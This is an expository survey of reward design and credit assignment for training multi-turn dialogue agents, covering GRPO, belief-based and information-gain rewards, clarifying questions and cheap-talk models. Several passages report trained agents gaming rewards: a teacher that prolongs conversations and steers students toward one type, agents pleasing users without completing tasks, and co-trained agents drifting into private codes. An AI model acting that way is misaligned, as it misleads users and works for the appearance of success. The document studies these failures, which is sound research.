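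Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method behind the reasoning models of the Chinese company DeepSeek, compares several conversations that start from the same point. It works as follows:

1. Choose a task, such as serving a customer who wants a flight.
2. Let the current policy hold several separate conversations from the same opening. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*, use eight.
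3. Give each finished conversation i a score Rᵢ.
4. Compute its advantage, Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the scores) / (standard deviation of the scores).
5. Make every token the agent wrote in that conversation more likely if Aᵢ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

The program also limits each update so that a few lucky conversations can't change the policy too much at once. It divides a token's probability under the new parameters by its probability under the old ones and clips this ratio to a narrow band around 1.

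Subtracting a baseline, a number that doesn't depend on the agent's choice, from the return leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The probabilities of all possible actions sum to 1, so Σ πθ ∇log πθ = ∇Σ πθ = ∇1 = 0. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a tutorial chapter on policy optimization, uses this fact to justify baselines, which make the gradient estimate less noisy. For a booking agent that asks half the time, subtracting its average return of 0.73 reduces the variance of a single-conversation estimate to about a fifth of its original value.

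Dividing by the standard deviation is riskier. Suppose a group consists of four conversations in which the agent asks and four in which it guesses, all with the same simulated user. If the user wants a flight and the questions succeed, asking scores 0.9 and guessing scores 0, so the advantages are +1 for asking and −1 for guessing. If the user wants the train, asking still scores 0.9 but guessing scores 1, so the advantages are reversed. The division makes a loss of 0.1 count as much as a gain of 0.9. Since 60% of users want the train, training will push the agent towards guessing, although asking scores higher on average.

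This happens only when asking a question lowers the reward and the blind guess is right more than about half the time. If questions carried no penalty, every conversation with a train customer would score 1, all the advantages in those groups would be zero, and the agent would learn only from conversations with flight customers. Leaving out the division also solves the problem. The formula in *SimpleTIR* (2025), a paper on training models to use tools, allows different divisors.

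GRPO gives every turn in a conversation the same credit. It reinforces a clumsy question if the conversation ends well, and discourages a good one if the agent later books the wrong ticket. These errors average out over enough conversations. But Zhang notes that agents now often work through 10 to 100 turns or more, so one bad step near the start can bring the same penalty to dozens of good ones.

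### Credit from each turn onward

An action cannot affect rewards that came before it, so it should get credit only for the rewards that follow, whose sum OpenAI's tutorial calls the reward-to-go. When the booking agent books after asking, the 0.1 for the question has already been deducted, so it shouldn't count in the credit for booking. Leaving out past rewards removes noise without changing the expected gradient, as the tutorial explains.

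Reward-to-go does not separate the turns when the only reward comes at the end, because it is then the same for every turn. Researchers can instead train a second network, called a critic, to estimate the expected return from each point in the conversation. The earlier agent that asks half the time has an expected return of 0.73 at the start. Its expected return becomes 1 after a useful reply and 0.6 after a useless one. The credit for the question is −0.1 + 1 − 0.73 = 0.17 in the first case and −0.1 + 0.6 − 0.73 = −0.23 in the second. This credit no longer depends on whether the final booking happens to be right, but it still depends on whether the reply happens to be useful.

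A critic makes errors, and *MICA* (2026), a method for training emotional-support dialogue, says these can accumulate over long conversations. The alternative is to compare several possible actions from the same state at every turn, but this soon becomes impractical. Comparing eight actions at each of five turns would require simulating 32,768 conversations.

*UserRL* compares simpler schemes in eight environments that Qian and colleagues built, each with a simulated user. In one, the agent books travel for someone with unstated preferences, and in another it guesses what the user is thinking of. They trained models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on five of the environments and tested them on all eight. They varied how they combined a conversation's rewards into a score and how they credited each turn. One way of combining rewards, the discounted sum, gives less weight to later rewards.

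| Credit for each turn | Score for the conversation | 8B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Plain sum | 0.508 | 0.466 |
| Equal | Discounted sum | 0.565 | 0.527 |
| Reward from that turn onward | Discounted sum | 0.554 | 0.490 |
| Own reward, rescaled to between 0.5 and 1 | Discounted sum | 0.534 | 0.515 |

Discounting raised the average by about 0.06 for both models. The two alternatives to equal credit lowered it slightly. Nearly half of the test tasks came from the travel environment, so the averages depend heavily on it.

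Qian and colleagues also tried giving each turn only its own immediate reward, and training quickly collapsed. In the guessing game, a clarifying question earns zero but narrows down the possibilities, so it may still make a later success possible. Next-turn reward fails the same way in the booking example. Their other turn-level schemes don't solve the problem either. The rescaled reward gives an insightful question and an irrelevant one the same credit when both earn zero, and crediting each turn with the reward from that turn onward favours turns close to the success, even if the decisive question came much earlier.

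Their results also fit the earlier point about rarely tried actions. Models that first imitated example conversations from GPT-4o started higher and kept improving under reinforcement learning, while models that skipped this step levelled off early. In some environments, imitating first more than doubled the final result. Reinforcement learning then led the agents to use more of the conversation. The untrained models typically earned their last reward by the second or third turn, while the best 8B model earned its last after 6.6 turns on average.

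The trained agents did even better with human partners than with GPT-4o in the two environments where Qian and colleagues tested both. The 4B model won 32 of 41 guessing games with people, compared with 25 with GPT-4o, and the 8B model's wins rose from 23 to 32. GPT-4o mostly answered "yes", "no" or "maybe", while people treated the game as a shared effort and added hints. The same questions therefore drew more information from people, though the gains were only seven and nine games.

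### Credit from the user's next reaction

The user's reply is evidence of how well the agent's previous turn worked. If a customer answers the agent's question with "plane", the question worked, whatever happens later. Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, base a training method called FACA on this observation.

In one setup, customer-service agents train by talking to a simulated user and operating tools, such as a reservation database. At the end of each conversation, a program checks the final state and gives a reward of 1 or 0. With each message, the simulator labels what the user is doing, but the agent never receives these labels. Confirming, closing the conversation or revealing information the agent asked for counts as +1, a vague reply as 0, and asking for clarification, challenging a proposal or changing one's mind as −1.

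Each label applies to everything the agent did after the user's previous message. Zhao and colleagues subtract from it the mean of the labels at the same point in the group's other conversations, then divide by the standard deviation of those labels. They add half of the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage. Comparing turns by position is crude, because two conversations may be about different things by their fourth turn. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) instead groups turns by the agent's own summary of the situation.

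The comparison is fair in that both kinds of agent trained with the same simulator, starting model and tasks, and differed only in how their turns got credit. Over three training runs, the average success rate on nine sets of test tasks rose from 34.7% to 40.6% for an 8B model and from 42.5% to 52.7% for a 14B model. FACA was ahead in every run. A control experiment with one 8B run per condition shows that the content and timing of the reactions matter:

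| Reaction credit | Average success (%) | Success on telecom tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 30.3 |
| Matched to the preceding turn | 39.4 | 47.4 |
| Shifted by one turn | 33.9 | 29.4 |
| Positive and negative assigned at random | 32.7 | 26.3 |
| Sign reversed | 15.1 | 17.1 |

The gains behind these averages are very uneven. The two telecom support test sets, out of nine in total, account for about 97% of the 14B model's total gain. On the other seven, its average rose by less than half a point. The 8B model gained about 2.7 points on those seven, even though its success on one set of retail tasks fell from 52.2% to 43.8%.

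Zhao and colleagues suggest that telecom is different because the user has to do part of the work. When the agent tells the user to change a phone setting, the user's reply shows whether the instruction worked. In a retail task, the user may never notice a mistake the agent makes in the database. In one telecom task, both 14B agents tried to use tools that only the user could operate. After two rejected attempts, the FACA agent handed control back to the user, who made four changes and ran a speed test that confirmed the repair. The other agent made five such attempts before reaching the error limit. This is only one task, but the FACA agent had learned to get something from the user that it could not supply itself, even though neither agent had been trained on telecom tasks.

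This result contradicts *UserRL* less than it seems to, because Qian and colleagues redistributed rewards that the environment already gave, whereas Zhao and colleagues added information from the replies. When Zhao and colleagues assigned that information at random, the benefit disappeared. Giving each turn different credit seems to help only if the credit reflects something about what the turn achieved.

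Reactions also provide a signal when final outcomes don't. Over 120 training steps, 39% of the groups for the 8B model and 31% for the 14B model were all successes or all failures, so every GRPO advantage in them was zero. The reactions within those groups could still differ. Zhao and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the signal from reactions caused the improvement.

*MIMESIS* uses more information from each reaction than whether it was positive or negative. After a conversation, a separate model reads the agent's response and the simulated user's private thoughts and next message, then writes a short note on how to improve the response. Training then gives more weight to the words in the original response that become more likely when the agent is given the note. With the same simulator, this raised the average score with nine other simulated users from 29.5 to 31.1.

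Any credit based on the user's reaction can reward an agent for pleasing the user without finishing the task. In the booking example, a lucky guess that brings a "thank you" earns as much credit as a question that reveals what the user wants. *EIBench* (2026), which trains agents to calm upset users, rewards each turn that makes the simulated user less distressed or more willing to engage, regardless of how the conversation ends. Zhao and colleagues keep the weight on reactions at half or less to reduce the risk that the agent learns to please the user instead of completing the task, but they acknowledge that the risk remains. During training, the share of positive reactions rose from 70% to 83%, partly because users confirmed more often. Their method also relies on labels that only a simulator provides, and they have not tested it with real users.

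### When the interlocutor is learning too

The interlocutor's terms drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on the agent's parameters. If one model plays both speakers with the same parameters, the interlocutor's terms stay in the gradient. Training on both speakers' turns could then raise the return by making the simulated customer easier to serve, which would not help with real customers.

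If the interlocutor is a separate model that is also learning, the formula still gives the right direction against the interlocutor's current version. But the interlocutor soon changes, so the agent's environment is non-stationary, in reinforcement learning terms. A question that drew a usable reply nine times in ten a week ago may do so half the time today, and what the agent learned last week is out of date.

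Papangelis, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Collaborative Multi-Agent Dialogue Model Training Via Reinforcement Learning*, trained two agents at once in this way. One agent had to find a restaurant in Cambridge with certain features, and the other had a database of restaurants. The paper treats the conversation as a stochastic game, which extends the usual reinforcement learning framework to several learners, each with its own actions and reward. The training algorithm changes an agent's policy quickly when the agent is doing worse than its past average and slowly when it is doing better, to give the other agent time to adapt.

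After 20,000 dialogues, the pair completed 66.3% of tasks, compared with 46.3% for a pair trained by imitation on recorded dialogues. Papangelis and colleagues think the main reason is that their method treats the conversation as a game between two learners. The comparison can't establish this, because the better pair was also the only one that learned from reward. A comparison with an agent trained by the same method with a fixed partner would have been a better test. They also report that standard policy-gradient algorithms did worse than both pairs, even with training adapted to a changing partner, but they give no figures.

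Their experiments with different rewards may matter more for conversation in general. When each agent was rewarded for success as seen from its own side, the pair did worse. The agent with the database asked fewer questions, and its partner did not repeat what it wanted after a wrong offer. Each could earn its reward without helping the other, so it had less incentive to draw out information.

When two learners do share a reward, their words may gradually lose their ordinary meanings, a problem researchers call semantic drift. Suppose the booking agent and a simulated customer train together, and the customer starts answering "seven" when it wants a plane. If the agent learns to book a flight after "seven", both earn the full reward, because the reward doesn't depend on using words in the ordinary way. An agent that relied on this code would not understand a real customer.

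The usual precaution is to keep one side fixed. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (Stöpler, Asadli et al., 2025) reports from earlier work that a fixed listener largely prevents drift because it keeps interpreting words as it learned to from ordinary text. Some drift is still possible, since the speaker can discover and exploit oddities in how the listener responds.

Their own experiment shows that a speaker's language can change substantially while the listener stays fixed. The speaker, a small language model, reads a passage and writes a summary. The listener, a frozen question-answering model, answers a question about the passage from the summary alone, and the speaker's reward depends on how closely that answer matches the correct one. With no penalty for length, the summaries grew from about half the length of the passage to more than 70%, and they resembled the original text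 more closely. With a strong length penalty, the speaker adopted a telegraphic style, dropping words such as articles and prepositions.

A preliminary test helps explain the telegraphic style. When Stöpler and colleagues removed the most common words from the passages, the listener answered only slightly worse, so the speaker gained little reward from including those words and was penalized for the extra length. Penalizing text to which the listener assigned low probability, instead of penalizing length, largely avoided the telegraphic style. None of the versions improved the speaker's grammar. The training was short and the models small, and each exchange consisted of a single message, so the speaker never had to ask anything. Even so, the fixed listener kept the speaker's language close to ordinary usage only where unusual wording made the listener's answers worse.

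## What makes a reply informative

FACA credits a turn for the user's reaction. Researchers can also reward a turn for how much the agent learns from the reply, which they usually quantify with a measure from information theory.

### Entropy and expected information gain

Suppose an agent has to find out which of 16 candidates another speaker has in mind, and considers all 16 equally likely. Its uncertainty, called entropy, is

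H = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

where p(z) is the probability the agent gives to candidate z and the sum runs over all the candidates. Sixteen probabilities of 1/16 give an entropy of 4 bits, which matches the four yes-or-no questions needed to halve 16 candidates down to one. The entropy is lower if the agent already favours some candidates, and zero if it is certain.

The expected information gain of a question is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the reply. With sixteen equally likely candidates, a question that splits them evenly leaves eight whatever the answer. The entropy falls from 4 bits to 3, so the gain is 1 bit.

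A question about a single candidate is much less informative. One time in 16, the answer is "yes" and no uncertainty remains. Otherwise, 15 candidates remain, with an entropy of 3.91 bits. The average remaining entropy is 15/16 × 3.91 = 3.66 bits, so the gain is only 0.34 bits.

These figures assume that the speaker always answers correctly. Suppose instead that he answers the halving question wrongly one time in ten, at random. After a "yes", the agent should give the eight matching candidates a combined probability of 0.9 and the other eight 0.1. It still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about which half contains the right candidate and 3 bits about which candidate in that half is right, or 3.47 bits in total. The gain is 0.53 bits instead of 1, so a 10% error rate removes nearly half the information.

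The speaker answers four halving questions in a row correctly only 66% of the time (0.9⁴), so an agent that treats every answer as correct picks the wrong candidate in about a third of games. To get close to certainty, the agent needs at least eight such questions, because it needs 4 bits of information and each answer gives about 0.53 bits (4/0.53 ≈ 7.5).

Replies are also more informative when the speaker knows more and admits what he doesn't know. A speaker who knows the answer to 80% of halving questions and says "I don't know" to the rest provides an average gain of 0.8 bits. If he flips a coin for the rest instead, he is right 90% of the time, but the average gain drops to 0.53 bits.

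The expected gain also equals H(X) − H(X | Z), where X is the reply and Z is the hidden candidate. This is how unpredictable the reply is now, minus how unpredictable it would be if the agent knew the candidate. A long, surprising anecdote can have a high H(X) and still give the agent no information about Z, because it would be just as surprising to someone who knew what the speaker wanted.

Language models generate probable text, but a probable question is not always informative. *What's to know?* (Abbasnejad, Wu and colleagues, 2018) studies a game in which one player asks questions to identify an object in a picture. A standard model builds its question from the most likely words. In the paper's example, it asks about a shirt, although the answer might not help. The paper's method adds the model's uncertainty about each word's value to the word's probability, and chooses "blue" instead.

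### Replies that inform, replies that change the decision, and replies that are easy to give

A reply can reduce the agent's uncertainty without changing what the agent does. The returning customer wants the train with probability 0.95. Suppose she answers "train or plane?" correctly nine times in ten. If she says "plane", the probability that she wants a flight rises from 5% to 32%. The question has an expected information gain of 0.12 bits, but its value of information is zero because the agent should book the train after either answer.

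A question that gains few bits can still matter a great deal. Suppose a catering agent considers 16 equally likely diets, of which 15 are mild preferences and one is a severe nut allergy. "Are you allergic to nuts?" gains only 0.34 bits, while "Do you like spicy food?" might gain a full bit. The allergy question is still better if a wrong meal could put the customer in hospital. Entropy does not account for the consequences of confusing one candidate with another. This helps explain why the version of REVOIR that chose questions to reduce uncertainty needed so many more of them.

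Some replies are merely long, or easy to give. An early attempt to reward easy replies is *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2016). Chatbots of the time, trained by imitation on film subtitles, often answered "I don't know what you are talking about", after which the conversation died. Li and colleagues wrote down eight such dull responses. They then penalised the agent for any turn that made them likely:

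r₁ = −(average over the eight dull responses of log p(response | turn), divided by the response's length).

The probability p comes from a separate chatbot trained by imitation, so the reward depends on a predicted reply rather than an actual one. Li and colleagues gave this term and a penalty for self-repetition weights of 0.25 each, and gave a measure of coherence a weight of 0.5. Two copies of the chatbot then talked to each other, and a policy-gradient method raised the total reward over up to five turns.

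The trained agent's simulated conversations lasted 4.48 turns on average, compared with 2.68 for the imitation model and 3.40 for a stronger baseline. But Li and colleagues counted a conversation as over when a speaker repeated itself or used one of eight dull phrases, so this measure nearly matched the reward. Human judgments are better evidence. Judges found the trained agent's turns easier to answer than the stronger baseline's in 52% of cases and harder in 23%. They also preferred its whole conversations by 72% to 12%, but rated its single replies about the same as the baseline's.

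The agent had learned to end its turns with a question. When asked its age, it replied, "I'm 16, why are you asking?" But these questions sometimes led to repetition. In one simulated dialogue, the speakers kept asking each other's name and age and answering "Daniel" and "Twelve". The questions were easy to answer and the answers were specific, but after the first round the answers added no information. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no handwritten reward can cover everything that matters in a good conversation.

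The penalty would also discourage a question that gets an honest "I have no idea", although that answer may be useful. Abbasnejad and colleagues point out that systems built to keep the other person talking and systems built to reach a goal have opposite criteria for success, since goal-directed systems do best when the conversation is short.

### Rewarding a rise in belief

When the true candidate z* is known, a simple way to score a reply is by how far it raises the agent's probability for that candidate. Let bₜ be this probability after turn t. The reward for the turn is

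log₂ bₜ − log₂ bₜ₋₁.

With 16 candidates and honest answers, a halving question always doubles the probability of the true candidate and earns a reward of 1. A question about one candidate earns 4 if that candidate is the true one and 0.09 otherwise, for an average of 0.34. This average equals the question's expected information gain, as it always does when the agent's probabilities are correct. The reward therefore favours informative questions without anyone having to list the candidates or calculate an entropy.

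Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, used this reward to train language models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to play Twenty Questions. A 14B model knew the secret word and answered. The procedure has four main steps:

1. The agent asks a question and receives an answer.
2. The training program reads off the probability that the agent's own model now gives to the true word as the secret.
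3. The program multiplies the rise in the logarithm of that probability by a weight of 0.1, ignores any fall, and adds the result to the reward for winning and the penalties for extra turns, repeated questions and malformed ones.
4. It compares each turn with the same turn in the other games of the group, instead of giving the whole game one GRPO score.

Before training, Auzina and colleagues checked that the signal tracked progress in the game. They had models read games played by another system and found that the probability of the true word rose over the game, and rose more in games that ended in success. They also let an agent try eight questions at each turn and keep the one that raised this probability most, which improved its success rate. A real player could not do this, because choosing the question this way requires knowing the true word.

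Training with the new reward worked better than rewarding the whole game. The table gives success rates on 433 words the agents had not trained on.

| Training | 1.7B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| Imitation, then GRPO on whole games | 16.5% | 24.4% |
| Imitation, then GRPO with belief reward | 24.8% | 33.7% |

Elsewhere, the paper twice gives the figure for the 4B model with the belief reward as 35.7%, which does not affect the ranking. DeepSeek-V3.2, a model more than 150 times larger, reached 14.4% without special training. The agents trained with the belief reward also cut repeated questions and game length faster than those trained on whole games, although both received a penalty for every turn.

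Even with a weight of 0.1 on the belief reward, a single lucky question could earn more than the 2 points for winning, because the logarithm of the probability can jump by more than 20 in a turn. With a weight of 0.5 or more, training collapsed. Training was most stable when falls in belief were ignored, but the rewards then no longer add up to the agent's total progress. If a misleading answer lowers the logarithm by 2 and a later one raises it by 3, the agent earns credit for 3 although it gained only 1.

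Some answers in these experiments were misleading. In one of the guessing games that Auzina and colleagues used to test the agents on new tasks, the simulated speaker denied that its city, Ujjain, was in India, then said in its next answer that it was in central India. In another conversation, a simulated customer's car changed from a Honda to a Toyota and back. Real speakers also make mistakes, but perhaps different ones. In the sample games for the word "honeycrisp", the agents won with questions that named other apples as well, so the success rates may overstate how well they played. But all the agents played by the same rules, so this doesn't explain the differences between their success rates.

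### Whose belief, and about what

The probabilities used to measure how informative a reply is can also come from a separate model. In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a language model other than the agent reads the conversation and estimates what kind of person the user is. The agent is a teacher, and the simulated student prefers either stories or hands-on activities. If the teacher asks how the student likes to learn, and the reply raises the estimated probability of the student's true type from 50% to 90%, the teacher gets a reward of 0.4 for that turn. The teacher also gets a reward for the finished conversation, which doesn't take the student's preference into account.

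In 75% of comparisons, an automated judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, rated the conversations as better adapted to the student than those of a teacher trained without the extra reward, but it preferred them for overall quality in only 40%. A version based on the logarithm of the probability did almost as well on adaptation (74%) and was preferred for quality in 57.5% of comparisons. The quality comparison gave the ordinary teacher an advantage, because researchers had trained its reward on preferences collected with the same judging prompt.

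When Wan and colleagues rewarded the level of the estimate at each turn instead of its rise, the teacher learned to prolong the conversation. An estimate of 90% added 0.4 to the reward on every turn (0.9 minus the 0.5 expected by chance), even if the student had said nothing new. Rewarding the rise removes this incentive because the rises add up to the final estimate minus the first one, however many turns there are.

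Another version rewarded certainty, measured as a fall in entropy, without checking whether the estimate was right. The teacher trained on it did best of all with students who liked hands-on activities and worst with those who liked stories. In one conversation, the student said they preferred stories and the teacher insisted on hands-on activities. Wan and colleagues call this "controlling behavior" and think the teacher was trying to make the classifier assign every student to the same type. The reward for certainty is the same whether entropy falls because the student answered sincerely or because the teacher pushed the conversation in a fixed direction. Wan and colleagues also blame the reward for the finished conversation, which favoured one style of teaching for everybody.

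Wan and colleagues justify rewarding the rise with a theorem about reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards to speed up learning. Under the theorem, the best policy stays the same if the added reward is the change in some function of the agent's beliefs. In a conversation that ends, however, this holds only if the function's final value is subtracted from the agent's reward. The rewards that Wan and colleagues list include no such subtraction, so their teacher gets more reward if it finishes better informed, even if the information was of no use.

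In the booking example, asking the returning customer which ticket she wants earns 0.9, less than the 0.95 from booking the train at once. If the agent also earned 0.2 per bit of information, a perfect answer would add 0.06, raising the reward for asking to 0.96. The agent would then bother a customer whose answer it could almost always predict. This problem doesn't arise in experiments where the information is always needed, such as Twenty Questions.

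### Counting candidates and details

When the candidates can be listed, a program can count how many each answer rules out. In *ECHO*, Nath, Anindho and Krishnaswamy (2026) trained a 1.5B model to identify a secret number between 1 and 100 by asking about properties such as whether it is even or divisible by 3. If 40 numbers fit the answers so far and the next answer leaves 10, the reward for that turn is 30/40 = 0.75. Small bonuses and penalties discourage repetition and encourage early solutions. As in Auzina and colleagues' work, the program compares each turn with the same turn in parallel games.

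The trained model found the number in 45.3% of games, up from 8.0% before training. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a far larger model with no special training, found it in 43.1%. A model trained with GRPO on the same rewards, added up over the whole game, reached only 14.7%. Both trained models earned points for eliminating numbers, so the difference came from giving each question credit for its own eliminations.

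An answer's value depends on the information the agent already has. Nath and colleagues found that the model trained on whole games often asked questions that would have been sensible at the start but could no longer exclude anything. About 39% of its turns were not plain repeats but still eliminated no numbers, compared with 19% for the ECHO model. After at least one such turn, the ECHO model won 32% of games and the model trained on whole games won 9%.

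Nath and colleagues prove that this kind of adaptation can be essential. For any number of turns d, they construct a task in which an agent that uses its current beliefs always succeeds, while one that ignores them succeeds with a probability of at most 2¹⁻ᵈ, or one in 16 for five turns. The proof does not show that ordinary conversations resemble these tasks.

Open conversation has no list of 100 candidates, so Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) count details instead in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*. They took 4,930 detailed requests that people had made to a commercial assistant, used language models to break each one into goals and specifics, then removed some of these. For example, "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points focusing on the economic implications" became "Help me work on this article". A simulated user has the full request and reveals a missing detail only if the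 agent asks about it.

Seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked anything at all on fewer than 11% of the vague requests. To train a model to ask, Zhang and colleagues prepared the conversations in advance:

1. A strong language model that can see the missing details proposes several questions for each point in a conversation.
2. The simulated user answers each question, and the program records which new details come out.
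3. The program continues from each productive answer and merges conversations that have revealed the same details, so that it doesn't explore the same situation twice.
4. Each question earns points for the details it revealed, up to a cap, plus a look-ahead value. This is the average quality of the final answers that the prepared conversations reach from there, less a penalty for length.
5. The agent learns from questions at the same point in a conversation, giving more weight to those with higher scores. It never sees the missing details itself.

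The look-ahead value rewards what a reply makes possible, so it is closer to the value of information than a count of details is. Removing each part of the reward in turn had different effects. Quality here means how well the final answer matches the full request, from 0 to 1. The two figures are for requests that lacked only the goal and requests that lacked both the goal and the details.

| Reward | Answer quality | Details per question turn |
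|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 0.64 / 0.67 | 0.76 / 0.87 |
| Without look-ahead | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.74 / 0.84 |
| Without immediate details | 0.60 / 0.66 | 0.68 / 0.85 |

Without the look-ahead value, the agent collected details almost as fast but gave worse answers. It had learned to ask questions that produce information, but learned less about which information the answer needed. The differences are modest, and the paper gives no margins of error.

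The full method trained a 27B model to ask a question on about 90% of vague requests, up from about 2%. The trained model asked on only 5% of requests that were already complete, whereas the same model asked on 43% of them when given a prompt that encouraged questions. Much of the improvement did not require comparing good questions with bad ones. A model that only imitated the highest-scoring conversations asked on 82% to 86% of vague requests and reached an answer quality of 0.60 and 0.63.

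### What training has to know

All these rewards use facts that an agent would not have in a real conversation.

| Study | Reward for a turn | What training must know |
|---|---|---|
| Auzina and colleagues | Rise in the agent's own log-probability for the true word | The word |
| Wan and colleagues | Rise in a classifier's probability for the user's true type | The type, and the list of possible types |
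| Nath and colleagues | Share of remaining candidates ruled out | All the candidates, and which ones each answer excludes |
| Zhang and colleagues | Details revealed, plus expected quality of the final answer | Every missing detail |

In a simulation, researchers give the simulated user its secret, so they can easily give it to the training program too. A company that trained on conversations with real customers could at best learn afterwards what the customers had wanted, perhaps from what they bought.

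It is risky for an agent to reward itself for becoming more certain without checking its beliefs against the truth, as the teacher that insisted on hands-on activities shows. ECHO's reward has the same weakness in principle. An answer that eliminates half the numbers earns 0.5 even if it is false and rules out the secret number. The reward worked because the simulated speaker was supposed to answer truthfully. In a second task, a building game with no exact list of possibilities, Nath and colleagues rewarded progress on the building instead.

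After training, the agent has to ask questions without any of these facts, so the skill must carry over to be useful. The 4B model that Auzina and colleagues trained only on Twenty Questions had a success rate 11 percentage points higher on customer-service problems, and 28.5 points higher on murder mysteries, than the model trained on whole games. Its success at Twenty Questions also held up when larger models gave the answers. But all these speakers were simulated. Zhang and colleagues think their own gains are probably an upper limit, because their simulated user always cooperates, while people give partial answers, change the subject or decline to say more. Nath and colleagues warn that their agents might ask human partners too many questions.

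### Speakers with interests of their own

The poor replies discussed so far came from speakers who misunderstood, didn't know or made a mistake. A speaker may also gain from misleading the agent. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled this case as a well-informed sender giving a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects both. Economists call such communication cheap talk, because the message itself doesn't change either side's payoff and nothing forces it to be true.

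Suppose an employee tells her company's booking agent how much comfort she needs on a trip, on a scale from 0 to 1. Only she knows her true need θ, and the agent considers every value equally likely. The agent's loss is the squared distance between θ and the level it books. The employee wants slightly more comfort than she needs, so her loss is the squared distance between θ + b and the booked level. Both know that the bias b is 0.1.

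Precise, honest reports cannot last. If the agent believed every number, an employee with a need of 0.5 would report 0.6. If the agent learned to subtract 0.1, she would report 0.7. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) notes that in this model the speaker can convey everything only if b is zero.

Vague reports can survive, however. Suppose she says either "basic" or "comfortable", and let k be the need at which she switches from one to the other. The agent books the middle of the range that each word covers, k/2 or (1 + k)/2. An employee whose need is exactly k must be indifferent between the two bookings, so the level she wants, k + b, has to lie halfway between them:

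k + b = 1/4 + k/2, which gives k = 1/2 − 2b.

With b = 0.1, the boundary is at 0.3 and the agent books 0.15 or 0.65. An employee with a need of 0.2 would like 0.3, which is closer to 0.15, so she says "basic". One with a need of 0.35 would like 0.45, which is closer to 0.65, so she says "comfortable". Neither gains by saying the other word. The boundary is below the middle because the agent must allow for employees' tendency to ask for more.

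Adding a third message doesn't work when the bias b is 0.1. *On the Price of Transparency* (2023) gives the boundaries for N messages as i/N + 2bi(i − N), for i from 1 to N − 1. With three messages, the first boundary would be at −0.07, which is outside the scale, so no employee would have a need low enough to send the lowest message. In general, N messages are possible only if b is below 1/(2N(N − 1)). *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025) gives an equivalent threshold. The limit is 1/4 for two messages and 1/12 for three, so a bias of 0.1 allows two messages but not three.

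The employee can phrase her reply in any number of ways, but the agent can only interpret it as one of two messages. Wording the question better would not remove this limit, because it comes from her interest in the outcome, not from any misunderstanding of the question. Her reply therefore carries at most 0.88 bits, while an exact report could carry as many bits as the scale allows.

The conflict also hurts the employee. With no message, the agent's average loss is 1/12, or 0.083, and two messages reduce it to 0.031. By the formulas in *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), the employee's average loss is the agent's plus b², or 0.041. If the agent could trust her to tell the exact truth, her loss would be only 0.01. She would be better off if she could commit to honesty, but once the agent believes her, she gains by exaggerating.

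The employee's replies can convey at most two distinct messages, and they may not convey even that many. If the agent ignores everything the employee says, she has no reason to choose her words carefully, and if she talks at random, the agent is right to ignore her. This outcome, called babbling, is always an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone. An agent that learns from a speaker who is also learning could therefore reach the babbling equilibrium, even though both would do better with two messages.

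The limits apply to speakers who pursue their own interests, and an honest speaker may reveal more. The benchmark *Truthful AI Advisors* uses this difference to test language models in the speaker's role. If a model conveys more distinctions than the most informative equilibrium allows, it has revealed more than its assigned interests would justify.

What the agent already knows can also affect how informative the replies are. In *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2010), the receiver has imperfect evidence of its own, which can make the speaker's messages less informative. A booking agent with access to the employee's past trips might therefore get less informative replies from her.

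Repeated conversations can make replies more informative. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* studies a speaker and a receiver who meet repeatedly, so how one conversation goes can affect the next. The receiver then chooses a compromise between their preferences, though one closer to its own. In the travel example, the agent would book slightly more comfort than the employee needs, which would give her a reason to keep telling it the truth.

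## What training on whole conversations has produced

A reward for information specifies what the agent should look for. Researchers have also rewarded agents for the outcome of a conversation, then tested whether the agents learn to get more information from the other speaker and whether this helps them.

### Image guessing and LMRL Gym

In 2017, Das, Kottur and colleagues, in *Learning Cooperative Visual Dialog Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained two agents to play a guessing game about photographs. The answerer sees a photo. The questioner sees only a one-sentence caption, for example about two zebras in a zoo, and must pick the photo out of a lineup after a fixed number of questions. After each answer, the questioner predicts the photo's feature vector, a list of numbers that an image-recognition network computes from the picture. Both agents receive the same reward for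 round t:

rₜ = (distance from the true vector before round t) − (distance after round t).

Like the rewards for a rise in belief, these add up over a whole game to the total improvement in the guess.

Earlier systems for talking about pictures had learned only from transcripts. At each turn, the training program gave the system a human conversation up to that point, compared its reply with the human one, and discarded the reply, so the system was never trained on what its own words would have led to. Das and colleagues started with this kind of imitation, then had the two agents play the game together. The imitating questioner asked what people tend to ask. After reinforcement learning, it asked more questions that the answerer was good at answering, and the pair became significantly better at the game. In the paper's example, the answerer can't see the sky in the zebra photo, so a question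 about clouds doesn't get a useful answer.

The questioner had therefore learned which of its words brought usable replies from this partner. But the answerer was learning at the same time, so we can't tell from the pair's improvement how much the questions contributed. Questions that suit one program also may not suit a person. In a simpler version of the game, agents that started without any language invented a private code, in which one symbol asked for the colour and another meant red. When Das and colleagues used real photographs, they avoided this by having the agents imitate human dialogue first.

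Abdulhai and colleagues built LMRL Gym in 2023 to let researchers compare training methods on the same tasks. Three of its eight tasks are conversations: Twenty Questions, Car Dealer, and Guess My City, in which the agent asks questions to work out where the other speaker comes from. The other five are text games, such as mazes and chess, that test particular abilities. Each task comes with recorded games to learn from and a simulator for testing. Many recordings contain poor play, so a good algorithm has to learn from the useful moves in lost games and ignore the bad moves in games that ended well.

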